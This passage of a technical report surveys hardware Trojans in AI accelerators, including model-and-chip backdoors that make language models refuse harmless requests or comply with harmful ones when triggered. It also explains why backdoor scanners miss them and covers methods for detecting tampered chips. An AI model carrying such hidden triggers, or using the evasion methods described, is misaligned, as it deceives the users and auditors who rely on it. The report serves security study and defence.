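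Steering the network towards a chosen wrong answer hardly worked. It raised the share of images given that answer by 1.15 percentage points on average, because the key determines when the error occurs but not how large it is.

The attack is also easy to notice because the network gets an entire class of ordinary images wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that future attacks might use rarer features as triggers.

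They also argue that the foundry doesn't need to know the weights, because it can measure how each neuron responds on the working chip. The simulation did not test this, and measuring a large network could be a lot of work.

### Leaking the weights

In 2023, Wu, Sreekumar and colleagues, in *Hardware Trojans in eNVM Neuromorphic Devices*, designed a Trojan that steals weights instead of causing errors. It is for analogue accelerators, which calculate with electric currents. Each memory cell holds a weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The input is a voltage, and the current through the cell is the voltage multiplied by the conductance. The currents from a column of cells add up on a shared wire, which gives the weighted sum:

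I = V1·G1 + V2·G2 + V3·G3

**Example – isolating one weight**

Suppose three cells store weights as conductances of 2, 5 and 3 microsiemens. With 1 volt on the first and third cells and none on the second, the total current is 2 + 3 = 5 microamperes. Someone who knows only the total cannot tell whether the two weights are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. If only the first cell receives 1 volt, the current is 2 microamperes, which gives the first weight.

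The attacker cannot measure this current directly, but a converter at the end of the wire turns it into pulses that show up in the chip's power use. A larger current produces faster pulses. Normally many converters work at once and their signals mix. The Trojan switches off all but one, so the attacker can match that converter's power use against reference measurements.

The person who inserts the Trojan doesn't need the weights. An accomplice who knows the network's structure buys the finished product, sends it images containing an activation code and measures its power supply. The accomplice has to repeat this for each converter and each cell.

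Wu and colleagues simulated a digit-recognition network with about 41,000 weights, using four types of memory. They recovered more than 90% of the weights with each type, but only if the converters were precise enough. With one type, increasing the converter's precision by two bits raised the share recovered from 64.1% to 97.1%. With 5-bit converters, the copied network's accuracy was within 2.65% of the original's.

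The Trojan takes up 0.28–0.87% of the chip's area, according to the researchers' poster. The upper end is above the 0.5% limit the paper sets for avoiding detection. The researchers did not have a chip made and left larger networks to future work.

Stealing the weights could give an attacker the model needed for a programmable Trojan, but the theft alone does not make the network fail. The attacker would still have to get the replacement weights into each target device.

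### Comparison with hard-wired weights

The following table compares these attacks with the one on hard-wired weights. In the four newer studies, the attacker is assumed not to know the weights when tampering with the chip or choosing the key.

| Study | Where the attack begins | What the attacker needs afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao (hard-wired weights) | Foundry or supplier of circuit blocks | A way to present the trigger | A chosen error on one input |
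| Warnecke and colleagues | Designer, supplier or foundry | The model, access to the device and a way to present the trigger | A chosen error on pictures with the trigger |
| Xu and colleagues | Foundry, on extra chips | A working chip to study and a way to sell the extra ones | Many errors in one class |
| Wu and colleagues | Designer, supplier or foundry | A finished device and power measurements | A copy of most of the weights |
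| *FINN-Tro* | Design software | Nothing | A fixed fault after a set number of images |

With hard-wired weights, one dishonest engineer can prepare the whole attack before the chip leaves the foundry. Loading the weights later gives the owner more chances to stop a precise attack, for example by restricting who can service the device or install updates. These measures do not prevent a fault that needs no further access, such as early wear.

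With a programmable Trojan, the attacker can also wait until years after manufacture to choose the victims and the error, and can adapt the Trojan when the model changes. A Trojan designed for one set of hard-wired weights, by contrast, becomes useless when the owner replaces the chip with a new version.

In practice, a manufacturer may know more than these studies assume, for instance because the customer plans to run a public model. A supplier that prepares both the model and the accelerator has the weights from the start. It can alter the two together, as in the attacks described in *HAMLOCK* and by Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*

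## What changes when the model and the chip are altered together?

A supplier that prepares both the model and the chip can split a backdoor between them. The edited weights detect the trigger, and a small circuit on the chip changes the answer. The edited model gives correct answers on a trusted computer even when the trigger is present, so a buyer who scans the model will not find a working backdoor.

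A group at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida developed this method for image classifiers in *HAMLOCK*. Amgain and colleagues, largely the same group, extended it to language models in November 2026.

### Dividing the work

Clements and Lao's 2018 Trojan responds to only one chosen image. A pattern that can appear on any image is harder for a circuit to recognise, because the rest of the image also affects the activations. A circuit that allowed for all this variation would need a lot of logic.

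In *HAMLOCK*, the network itself detects the pattern. The attacker edits the weights of one neuron, or of three neurons in different layers, so that their activations become unusually high when the pattern is present. One circuit on the chip monitors these neurons by checking only a few bits of each activation. When it detects the high activations, a second circuit raises the score of the attacker's chosen class.

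**Example – a split backdoor**

A network reads traffic signs, and the trigger is a small red square. The network scores a picture of a stop sign 9 for "stop" and 4 for "right of way". If the picture contains the square, the edited neuron's activation jumps from 0 to 50, but the scores stay the same because this neuron has almost no effect on the later layers.

The circuit on the tampered chip detects the high activation and adds 10 to the score for "right of way", which becomes 14.

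| Where the model runs | Stop sign without the square | Stop sign with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted computer | Stop | Stop |
| Tampered chip | Stop | Right of way |

Adding a circuit to a model with an ordinary backdoor doesn't work as well. The researchers trained such a model on poisoned pictures and found that no single neuron clearly separated pictures with the trigger from pictures without it. A circuit would have to monitor many neurons at once, which would make it larger and easier to find.

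*HAMLOCK* also describes a forerunner from 2018 called Hu-Fu, in which the attacker trains a network to make an error only when the hardware switches on a hidden part of the network. In one network, the hidden part took up five of every nine weights in a filter. The switch was often a physical wire, so someone had to reach the device to use it, whereas the attacker in *HAMLOCK* only has to present the trigger.

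The circuit can also combine several signals. In one test, two squares in the bottom corners of the picture always caused the error together, but neither ever did alone. The researchers suggest that a circuit could also wait for several patterns in a set order, or for a car to reach a certain mileage, but they give no test results for these triggers.

### Results on images

The researchers tested the attack on handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB), small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). The trigger was a square of nine pixels. They counted an attack as successful when the system gave the attacker's chosen answer.

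| Images | Largest loss of accuracy on ordinary images, in points | Success without the Trojan, at most | Success with the Trojan, one neuron | Success with the Trojan, three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 1.0 | 0.2% | 100% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.7 | 0.6% | 100% | 94–96% |
| ImageNet | 2.6 | 0.1% | 100% | 93–97% |

The accuracy losses come from the researchers' text, but their detailed results include slightly larger ones, such as 2.8 points for a three-neuron attack on ImageNet. An owner who had measured the original model's accuracy could notice a loss of this size, but might attribute it to quantization.

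The three-neuron version is less reliable because its neurons are deeper in the network, where the pattern affects them less directly. The researchers developed it in case a defender examines the first layer's neurons one by one.

They designed the circuits and used commercial design software to estimate their size and power use in a 45nm process, but did not have a chip made. The one-neuron Trojan takes up about 71 square micrometres and the three-neuron Trojan about 100. The accelerators that would contain them measure between 95,000 and 2.8 million square micrometres, so the Trojan adds at most 0.1% to the area.

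The increase in power use ranges from less than 0.01% to 3.39%. The highest figure is for an accelerator that uses only 0.7 milliwatts, so even a tiny circuit makes a noticeable difference.

The abstract of *HAMLOCK* (USENIX Security, August 2026) calls the Trojan "undetectable". The researchers reason that normal differences between chips would hide such a small circuit, but they rely on the Trojan's estimated size and ran no hardware tests, which they considered impractical. Their argument is weaker for the accelerator whose power use rises by 3.39%.

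The attack may also be harder in practice than in the experiments. The researchers pasted the square into the image files, so the results don't show whether a camera would reproduce a nine-pixel pattern well enough to activate the neuron.

The models also used 32-bit floating-point numbers, and most versions of the circuit read the exponent bits, which record a number's rough size. Many chips for small devices store activations as 8-bit integers, which have no exponent bits. An attacker would need a different circuit for these chips, and rounding could make the signal harder to detect.

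### Why scanning the model is not enough

The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme on hidden backdoors in AI models from 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main detection methods that the programme produced. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the defender has other models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input pattern that sets off the backdoor. It takes much more computing power, but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

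A backdoor split between the model and the chip is hard to detect with either statistical tests or trigger inversion. Changing one neuron among thousands hardly affects the statistics. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that changes the model's answer, but the trigger has no effect on the edited model's answer unless the model runs on the tampered chip.

*HAMLOCK* tested one scanner of each type, MNTD for the weights and Neural Cleanse for the trigger. Neither flagged any of the edited models, but both also missed every model with DFBA, an ordinary backdoor used for comparison. The results therefore do not show that splitting the backdoor made it harder to find.

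Two other tests, IBD-PSC and TED, provide better evidence. They examine how the model processes each picture and flag any that seem to contain a trigger. With DFBA, they caught 81% to 100% of the triggered pictures and wrongly flagged at most about 10% of ordinary ones. With *HAMLOCK*, they flagged triggered pictures about as often as ordinary ones. Both tests need access to the model's internals, so the researchers ran them without the Trojan.

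A buyer of a finished chip can usually observe only its inputs and outputs. Two tests that need only these, STRIP and BBCaL, did little better than guessing even when the Trojan was active, but they did about as badly with DFBA. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that "these same tools" catch an ordinary backdoor almost every time, but only two of the six, IBD-PSC and TED, do.

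Neither retraining the models nor pruning their inactive neurons removed the backdoor, and the attack still succeeded on about 90–100% of triggered pictures. Retraining corrects errors, and the edited model itself makes none on triggered pictures. The researchers adjusted the one-neuron attack before the pruning test, although they write in the abstract that it gets past defences "without any adaptive optimization".

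Even on an untampered chip, the compiled program can behave differently from the model a buyer has scanned. The compiler, which translates the model into instructions for a particular processor, may reorder sums to save time. Because computers round their results, (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c).

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, designed models that turn these tiny differences into a backdoor. Four detectors found nothing in the models before compilation, but after compilation with unmodified compilers, the trigger worked every time. A buyer can at least examine the compiled program, which contains the whole backdoor, whereas a backdoor split between model and chip is complete only when the edited model runs on the tampered chip.

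### From a wrong label to a false reply

An image classifier gives one answer, so the Trojan only has to raise one score. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it.

**Example – one fixed change**

A user asks for the capital of France. If the circuit keeps raising the score of the token "No", the model writes "No No No No". If the circuit raises the score only once, the model writes "No" and then continues on its own, perhaps with "problem, it's Paris".

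Suppose the attacker wants the model to output "I don't like Paris" to a user who asks about Paris and "I don't like chess" to one who asks about chess. The circuit would have to raise the scores of several tokens in the right order and select the last one based on the prompt.

The chip could instead steer the model by changing its activations to push it towards a certain kind of reply. In Llama-2-7B, this means adding a list of 4,096 numbers to the activations, and the chip has to store the list. Amgain and colleagues tried storing only part of it. The model refused at most 82% of triggered prompts with half the numbers and at most 27% with 100 numbers, compared with about 8% without steering.

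An attacker who can alter both the model and the chip can store a false reply in the model's weights. The attacker edits the model so that a certain internal pattern makes it write the reply, and chooses a pattern that ordinary text is very unlikely to produce. When the trigger appears, the chip inserts the pattern once. The model then writes the reply itself and can fit it to the prompt.

The edited model can detect the trigger and produce the false reply, but it needs the tampered chip to connect the two.

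Recognising the trigger was also harder than with images, because a word can appear anywhere in a text and its context affects the activations. The researchers first had the circuit look for a single high activation, as in *HAMLOCK*. The most reliable version of this design recognised 98% of triggers, but WeightWatch, a tool that looks for traces of edited weights in a model's activations, flagged 87.5% of the triggered prompts. In the final design, the circuit compares several activations, so none has to be unusually high.

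### Results on language models

Amgain and colleagues tested three kinds of false reply: the model expresses dislike of whatever the user asks about, answers a harmless request with "No", or complies with a harmful request it would normally refuse. The table gives the success rate on triggered prompts with the Trojan and, in brackets, without it.

| Model | Weights | Dislike | Refusal | Harmful request |
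|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 1.5 billion | 93.7% (3.4%) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.1 billion | 96.7% (0.5%) | 99.9% (3.3%) | 82.4% (3.1%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.7 billion | 90.1% (1.2%) | 99.7% (9.4%) | 82.0% (0%) |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 16 billion | 89.3% (1.1%) | 93.0% (2.8%) | 69.2% (13.2%) |
| Llama-2-70B | 70 billion | 96.0% (1.3%) | 91.5% (1.3%) | 78.2% (10.1%) |

The abstract gives a top success rate of 99.5% for triggers in the prompt, slightly below the two best results in the table. Refusal is the easiest task because the reply is always the same short word. Harmful requests are harder because the model has to write a harmful answer, which a separate program then judges. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

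The edits did little damage to the models' other abilities. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the scores of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-2-7B changed by less than one percentage point.

*Triggers in the model's own text*

The trigger can also be a word that the model writes. Suppose the trigger is "OpenAI" and a user asks the model to recommend an AI assistant. The prompt doesn't contain the trigger, but the attack starts as soon as the model writes "OpenAI". A filter that checks only prompts cannot prevent this.

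The circuit can restrict the attack to such cases because an accelerator processes the prompt and the reply in separate phases, and the circuit can detect which one is running. A backdoor in the weights alone cannot use this signal.

In the main test, which covered only refusals, this version succeeded 99.7% of the time with Qwen2.5-3B and 99.9% with Llama-2-7B. In a separate test with "OpenAI" as the trigger, it succeeded only 76% of the time, compared with 15% without the Trojan. In that test, the Trojan never responded to names of similar companies or products, whereas a software-only backdoor responded to 70% of prompts about them.

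*Refusals without a trigger*

The Trojan sometimes activates by mistake. For Llama-2-70B, the share of ordinary prompts that the model refused rose from 1.2% without the Trojan to 7.0% with it. For DeepSeek-MoE-16B, it rose from 2.1% to 9.2%.

A buyer could look for this difference without knowing the trigger. If they ran 1,000 ordinary prompts through Llama-2-70B on both a trusted computer and the chip, they would expect about 12 refusals on the computer and 70 on the chip. The test would be less useful for Llama-2-7B, where refusals rose only from 6.9% to 8.7%, or for the dislike task, where the increase was at most about one percentage point.

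*Scanners for language models*

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that reconstructs likely triggers from text the model has memorised. Models with ordinary backdoors tend to reproduce some of the examples an attacker trained them on, including the trigger. Their attention to the trigger is also almost independent of the rest of the prompt, and incomplete versions of the trigger often activate the backdoor.

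Amgain and colleagues ran this scanner on their edited models, and it never recovered the trigger. Microsoft warns that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed reply, but the refusal task uses a fixed reply, so this limit doesn't explain the failure. No text makes the edited model write the false reply on a trusted computer, so the scanner has no complete backdoor to reconstruct.

For comparison, the researchers planted an ordinary backdoor in the same models with a method called BadEdit. WeightWatch flagged every prompt that triggered this backdoor and fewer than 10% of ordinary prompts. It flagged prompts that triggered the split backdoor about as often as ordinary ones.

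One test, BEAT, did catch the complete system. It compares the start of a reply with the refusal a normal model would give, and it detects only attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests. When the false reply began immediately, BEAT caught 93% of triggered prompts with Llama-2-7B and 97% with Qwen2.5-3B. It caught at most 12% when the model began with a normal refusal and switched to the false reply later. Refusals vary more after the first few words, which makes a false reply harder to distinguish from a normal one.

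Swarup Bhunia, who worked on both studies, told Help Net Security that monitoring a model's internal behaviour during use can be "very effective". But the monitor would have to get the model's activations from the chip, and a buyer who suspects the manufacturer may not be able to trust those activations.

### The hardware cost of the language-model attack

Amgain and colleagues added their circuit to an existing FPGA design that runs a tiny language model with 260,000 weights. According to the design software, the number of lookup tables rose by 4, from 232,998, and the number of flip-flops, which each store one bit, rose by 6, from 141,738. Estimated power use rose by 0.07%.

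The Trojan must take up more than the four extra lookup tables measured. It compares several pairs of 32-bit numbers. Each pair has 64 bits, and a lookup table on this type of FPGA takes at most six input bits. The figure of four is the difference between two runs of software that rearranges the whole design each time, and the researchers say that its results vary slightly. The software probably saved some logic elsewhere in the second run. The Trojan is still likely to be very small compared with the rest of the design.

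The design is also far smaller than the models in the attack experiments. Even GPT-2-XL has more than 5,000 times as many weights. In a larger accelerator, the Trojan would probably take up a smaller share of the circuit. But the accelerator might also calculate each layer in many steps, and the Trojan would then need extra logic to find the right activations at the right moment.

The researchers simulated the circuit and confirmed that it replaces the intended activations. They state that this shows the hardware works, not that the attack succeeds. They measured the attack's success rates separately, on the larger models, and did not combine the two parts in a physical device.

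Such an experiment may be possible on a small board. *Pushing up to the Limit of Memory Bandwidth and Capacity Utilization* (2025) describes an accelerator that runs Llama-2-7B on an FPGA board with 4 gigabytes of memory. The accelerator stores each weight in 4 bits, so a test on this board would also show whether the edits survive rounding.

### Who could edit both?

Both studies assume that the supplier can edit the weights as well as the circuit. This is realistic when a customer hires the supplier to adapt a model to a chip, because the supplier needs the model file and may have good reasons to change it, such as quantization. The customer then cannot detect tampering just by comparing the file's hash with the original's, because legitimate changes would also alter the hash.

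A foundry that makes a general accelerator has no model file to edit. It could work with someone who publishes an edited model on a public website, but the attack would succeed only if a customer ran that model on the tampered chips. On a chip that runs many models, the attackers would also need to control the compiler so that the edited neurons run on the tampered circuits.

An owner can prevent this kind of attack by loading their own clean copy of the weights. The circuit on the chip then has no edited neurons to monitor, and a language model has no planted false reply to produce. Loading clean weights does not stop a Trojan that works with an untouched model file, such as the one Warnecke and colleagues designed.

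With hard-wired weights, the owner cannot load a clean copy, but the foundry has to change the chip's layout to alter a weight instead of just editing a model file. In the design by Liu and colleagues, the foundry would have to move wires in the metal layers that contain the weights and add the Trojan's gates below them. A buyer who physically inspected the chip would then have more alterations to find.

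The foundry would also have less reason to split the backdoor. The split is meant to get an edited model past a scanner, but the designer's file would still be clean, and *HAMLOCK* describes recovering the weights from a finished chip as practically impossible. A foundry that could rewire the weights could put a complete, ordinary backdoor in them without adding a gate.

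## Can the buyer detect a tampered chip?

A buyer who designed the chip can often detect tampering by photographing the silicon with an electron microscope and comparing the pictures with the layout. This destroys the chip and can take days. Cheaper methods leave the chip intact, but they can miss a small Trojan or one that stays dormant during the test.

A company that buys someone else's accelerator is in a weaker position, because it usually has no layout to compare the pictures with.

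| Method | What the buyer compares | What it needs | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional testing | The chip's answers with the expected ones | Test inputs and a trusted copy of the model | Testing time | Rare triggers, and leaks that leave the answers unchanged |
| Power, timing and electromagnetic measurements | The chip with a golden chip, which is known to be unaltered | A golden chip and measuring equipment | Measuring every chip | Changes smaller than the normal differences between chips |
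| Checking the design files | The design with its specification or a set of rules | The files and engineers to write the rules | Engineering time | Anything added later, including at the foundry |
| Monitoring in use | The chip's present behaviour with its earlier behaviour | Sensors and someone to act on an alarm | Extra chip area | Trojans that have not yet been activated |
| Imaging | Photographs of the circuit with the layout | The layout, an electron microscope and chips to destroy | Microscope time | Look-alike gates, and changes in layers nobody photographs |

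Researchers who design Trojans for neural networks tend to doubt that these methods would work. Clements and Lao expect most of them to miss their attack because it changes so little of the circuit. *HAMLOCK* calls detection "almost impossible" for Trojans of the size it estimates, and Warnecke and colleagues consider a full inspection of the chip "out of reach in practice".

None of these groups looked for its Trojan with a microscope or measured its power use or emissions. They reasoned mainly from the small size of the added circuits, which matters a great deal for power measurements but much less for photographs.

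### Testing the answers

Functional testing works well for detecting faults that appear often. A buyer can run the quantized model in software, give the chip the same inputs and compare the outputs, as Warnecke and colleagues suggest. The inputs don't need labels, because the buyer is only checking whether the outputs match.

The number of inputs the buyer needs depends on how rare the trigger is. If a share p of inputs activates the Trojan, the chance of activating it at least once in n random tests is

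P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The trigger in Frman and colleagues' attack occurs in about one in 100,000 inputs. A test with 10,000 random images has about a 10% chance of activating it, and a test with 300,000 has a 95% chance. At 30 images a second, the longer test takes less than three hours.

More testing of this kind doesn't help if the Trojan responds only to one image chosen by the attacker, because p is then practically zero. If the buyer does find a wrong answer, they know that something is wrong but not what the trigger is. Warnecke and colleagues write that suitable methods for this kind of combined hardware and software testing don't exist yet.

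Many chips also test themselves when switched on. In a built-in self-test, one circuit feeds a fixed series of patterns into the logic, and another compresses the outputs into a short number called a signature, often 32 bits long. The chip passes if the signature matches the expected value.

*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) explains how an attacker can get past this test. A faulty circuit produces the right 32-bit signature by chance about once in 4.3 billion cases. A foundry that knows the test patterns can simulate different changes until it finds one that gives the right signature, and a few billion simulations are feasible.

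One attack targets a random number generator whose output should take 2^128 guesses to predict. The attacker alters the chemical impurities in a few transistors, which reduces the number of guesses needed to 2^32. The altered generator still passes its self-test and the standard tests of randomness.

### Inputs that expose changed weights

Some tests use inputs designed to reveal small changes in a network's weights. Ordinary images are not ideal because many weights have little influence on the network's output for any one image.

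**Example – choosing a test input**

A neuron should calculate 0.5·x1 + 0.2·x2, and the chip rounds the result to a whole number. Someone has changed the second weight from 0.2 to 0.3.

| Input (x1, x2) | Correct result | Tampered result | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5 and 5 |
| (2, 10) | 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 |

The input (2, 10) reveals the change because x2 is large, so the second weight has a strong effect on the result.

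For a whole network, software can search for an input x that makes the following sum as large as possible:

S(x) = Σ_w (∂F(x)/∂w)²

Here F(x) is the network's score for input x, and the sum covers all the weights the buyer wants to check. The search resembles training, except that it adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed. The buyer then runs the chosen inputs on the chip and compares the scores with those from the software. Comparing scores reveals more than comparing final answers, since a changed weight can shift a score without changing which class scores highest.

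This should work against a foundry that has altered hard-wired weights by moving their wires, because the chip uses the altered weights for every input. It should also work against Warnecke and colleagues' programmable Trojan, but only after the attacker has armed it, for instance during a workshop visit. A test at delivery would miss this Trojan because the chip would still be using the correct weights.

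The method fails against Clements and Lao's 2018 Trojan, because the chip gives the correct scores for every input except the trigger.

### Power, timing and electromagnetic emissions

Extra gates use power, and extra wires slow the signals they are connected to. A buyer can measure these side channels and compare them with measurements from a golden chip, without waiting for a wrong answer.

A Trojan's power use is hard to detect because chips differ even when they come from the same masks. Perez and Pagliarini had 25 packaged samples of their test chip, which contained four encryption circuits. The circuit that used the most power averaged about 101 milliwatts, with a variation of about 11 milliwatts from chip to chip. In their simulations, the Trojan's oscillator used at most 0.25 milliwatts, so the normal variation was more than 40 times the signal a buyer would be looking for.

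A timing test would not have done much better. In one of the other circuits, the Trojan used part of a 20-picosecond safety margin, about 2% of a clock cycle, so the circuit still met its timing requirements.

A buyer has a better chance of detecting a Trojan by measuring the chip's power at the right moment. The Trojan in the slower version of the same encryption circuit uses 20 to 32 microwatts, only about 1% of the circuit's power during encryption. But it starts after an encryption job has finished, when the idle circuit leaks only about 132 microwatts, plus the power for its clock. An accomplice must be able to read the key from these power changes, so a buyer who takes the same measurements at the same time could see them too. A Trojan that only changes a network's answer doesn't need to send such a signal.

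Published rules of thumb for the smallest detectable Trojan vary. Dubrova and colleagues put the limit at a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design's size. *A Survey Report on Hardware Trojan Detection by Multiple-Parameter Side-Channel Analysis* (2023) considers a Trojan's effect on power negligible below a thousandth. It recommends combining several measurements because a tampered chip may look normal on any one of them.

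By these rules, most of the Trojans in *HAMLOCK* would be hard to find, though perhaps not the one that raises power use by over 3%. Clements and Lao suggest a remedy they did not test, which is to train networks to be more robust so that an attacker would have to change more neurons, making the Trojan large enough to measure.

*Where does the golden chip come from?*

If the foundry has changed the masks, every chip it delivers contains the Trojan. The buyer therefore has no clean chip to use as a reference, and comparing the delivered chips with each other will not reveal the Trojan.

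Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, avoid this problem by comparing a chip's electromagnetic measurements with one another. If the Trojan is active during some measurements and dormant during others, the measurements fall into two groups instead of one. The groups were clearly separate in tests on encryption circuits with four different Trojans. But the method works only if something activates the Trojan while the buyer is measuring, a limitation it shares with functional testing.

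### Checking the design files

Before manufacture, a designer can search the design files for Trojans that came in with a purchased circuit block, a compromised design tool or a dishonest employee. In formal verification, software proves whether a rule holds for every possible input, so engineers don't have to guess what triggers a Trojan.

In *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, Chen, Huang and colleagues added Trojans to a circuit that recognises handwritten digits with 99.64% accuracy. The Trojans activate a set number of clock cycles after a particular sequence of inputs. Four of them feed wrong pixels or weights into the calculation. The mildest reduced accuracy to 96.96% and the worst to 6.32%. Another sends the weights out of the chip without changing the accuracy.

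The researchers first simulated the circuit with random images for seven days, and no Trojan activated. They then used a commercial verification program to check two rules:

1. The pixels and weights used in the calculation must come from the chip's memory.
2. The weights must not reach the chip's output without passing through the calculation.

The program found a forbidden path in every tampered design and took 0.3 seconds on average. The trigger did not affect detection, because the path is part of the circuit even while the Trojan is dormant.

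The same people wrote the Trojans and the rules, so the test is easier than a real search. A Trojan that alters an activation on its normal route through the network would break neither rule. To find it, engineers would need rules for the arithmetic, and proving these for a network with millions of weights is a much larger task than checking paths in a small one. They would also have to replace the first rule for chips with hard-wired weights, because those weights do not come from memory.

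Checking the design files cannot reveal a change that someone makes later at the foundry. Perez and Pagliarini added their Trojans to a finished layout, so the original designer would have found nothing wrong in their own copy of the files, even though every chip contained four Trojans.

### Monitoring in use

A buyer can keep measuring a chip after installing it to try to detect when a Trojan becomes active. Equipment outside the chip is bulky and picks up a weak signal, so Wang, Panoff and colleagues built the sensors into the chip (*Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization*, 2024).

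The researchers had an encryption chip manufactured in a 65nm process, with a grid of wires in its top two metal layers. Switches at the 1,296 crossings connect the wires into coils, which pick up the magnetic field of the circuits below. By changing the switches, they can move or resize a coil to find which part of the chip a signal comes from.

The sensors detected all four Trojans on the chip within 10 milliseconds of activation. They picked up a signal from the encryption circuit about 112 times as strong as the noise, compared with about five times for an external probe. The switches added about 5% to the chip's area.

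These Trojans were large. The smallest contained 329 of the chip's 28,806 logic cells (1.1%), and the largest contained 7.6%. Wang and colleagues report that methods using ordinary external probes miss the smallest of the four. Their experiment does not show whether the built-in sensors would detect a Trojan a tenth that size or smaller, as in *HAMLOCK*.

The alarm may also come after the car has used the wrong answer, since a Trojan that makes the chip misread one traffic sign may be active for only a few milliseconds. The owner would still learn that the chip is unsafe, which is useful if thousands of other cars contain the same chip.

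A dishonest foundry also makes the sensors, so it could try to disable them. Wang and colleagues expect a disabled sensor to fail its tests. They add that a designer can inspect the top two metal layers fairly easily, because these are usually the thickest.

### Photographing the silicon

The best evidence on detection comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 paper in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues report an experiment on real chips. The German Federal Criminal Police Office took part in the research.

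The researchers had four chips, made in 90nm, 65nm, 40nm and 28nm processes, and their layouts. They could not add Trojans to finished chips, so one team changed the layouts. This produced the same kind of mismatch between chip and layout that a foundry would create by departing from the designer's file. The other team had to find the differences without knowing where they were.

The first team changed each chip's layout at ten random positions. Four of the changes replaced a logic cell with filler, so that the foundry would appear to have added a gate to the chip. The other six replaced a logic cell with a different one. Across all the chips, the 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells.

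The researchers milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, which contains the logic cells. They then took several thousand images with an electron microscope and used software to join them and line them up with the layout.

The software then searched for vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots. Filler cells have none, so a dot in a filler cell suggests an added gate. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with another of the same type. A cell labelled NAND that doesn't look like the other NAND cells is suspicious.

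| Process | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | False alarms | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 4 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 53 hours |
| 28nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 17 | 3 of 6 | 343 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28nm chip. The software took two to five hours per chip and raised 517 false alarms in total, about one for every 6,600 cells. A person can check that many images in a reasonable time.

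Dirt caused some of the false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* notes that a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28nm chip. The researchers expected better results from a clean room and a microscope designed for chips.

This experiment contradicts the general claim that a small Trojan is undetectable. The planted changes made up about 0.001% of the chip, compared with the 0.1% that *HAMLOCK* gives for its largest Trojan. A larger chip takes longer to search in photographs, but its size doesn't hide an added gate the way normal power variation does.

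Most neural-network Trojans require added gates. *HAMLOCK*'s smallest Trojan would probably need a few dozen in a 45nm process, and a buyer has to notice only one of them. The 16 added cells, all of which were found, are a small sample, so the true miss rate could be as high as 17%. Even at that rate, the chance of missing all of five added gates is only about one in 7,000 if the misses are independent. They might not be, since a single hair could cover all five gates.

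Warnecke and colleagues were more pessimistic partly because they considered a different buyer. Someone who buys a closed accelerator would have to photograph every layer, reconstruct the circuit and then decide whether any part of an unfamiliar design is malicious. Puschner and colleagues already had the layout, so they only had to find where the chip differed from it.

### Cells with opposite logic that look the same

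In 2026, Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the same images to find out why the 28nm chip was harder. The images might have been too poor, or the cells too similar.

They averaged up to 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise and produce a clean map of its vias. They then checked whether each cell on the chip matched the map for its own type better than the maps for other types. The slowest step for the 28nm chip took 20 hours on a laptop, and people needed two to four hours to check the maps.

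The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original team had missed. The comparison did not cover the 16 added cells, which the original team had already found. The new method raised 30 false alarms on the 90nm chip, 16 on the 40nm and 91 on the 28nm, but more than 5,000 on the 65nm, where the software misclassified bright spots in the images as vias. The older method had raised only six false alarms for replaced cells on that chip, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods.

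The planted changes were random, whereas a skilled attacker would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared all pairs of cells with the same width but different functions, and scored each pair by the share of vias that line up. For example, if 12 of the 16 vias in two cells match, the score is 0.75.

The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older processes and 0.5 for 28nm. Some pairs had a score of 1, which means that their vias were in the same places:

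| Process | Pairs with identical vias | Functions |
|---|---|---|
| 90nm | 1 | XOR and XNOR |
| 65nm | 0 | The closest pair, XOR and XNOR, scored 0.97 |
| 40nm | 1 | A cell that always outputs 1 and a cell that always outputs 0 |
| 28nm | 5 | Four pairs of buffer and inverter, one of XOR and XNOR |

The two gates in each of these identical pairs have opposite functions. A buffer passes on its input, while an inverter turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 when they match. Swapping one gate for the other inverts a signal without changing any wires, and a sharper picture of the vias would not reveal the swap.

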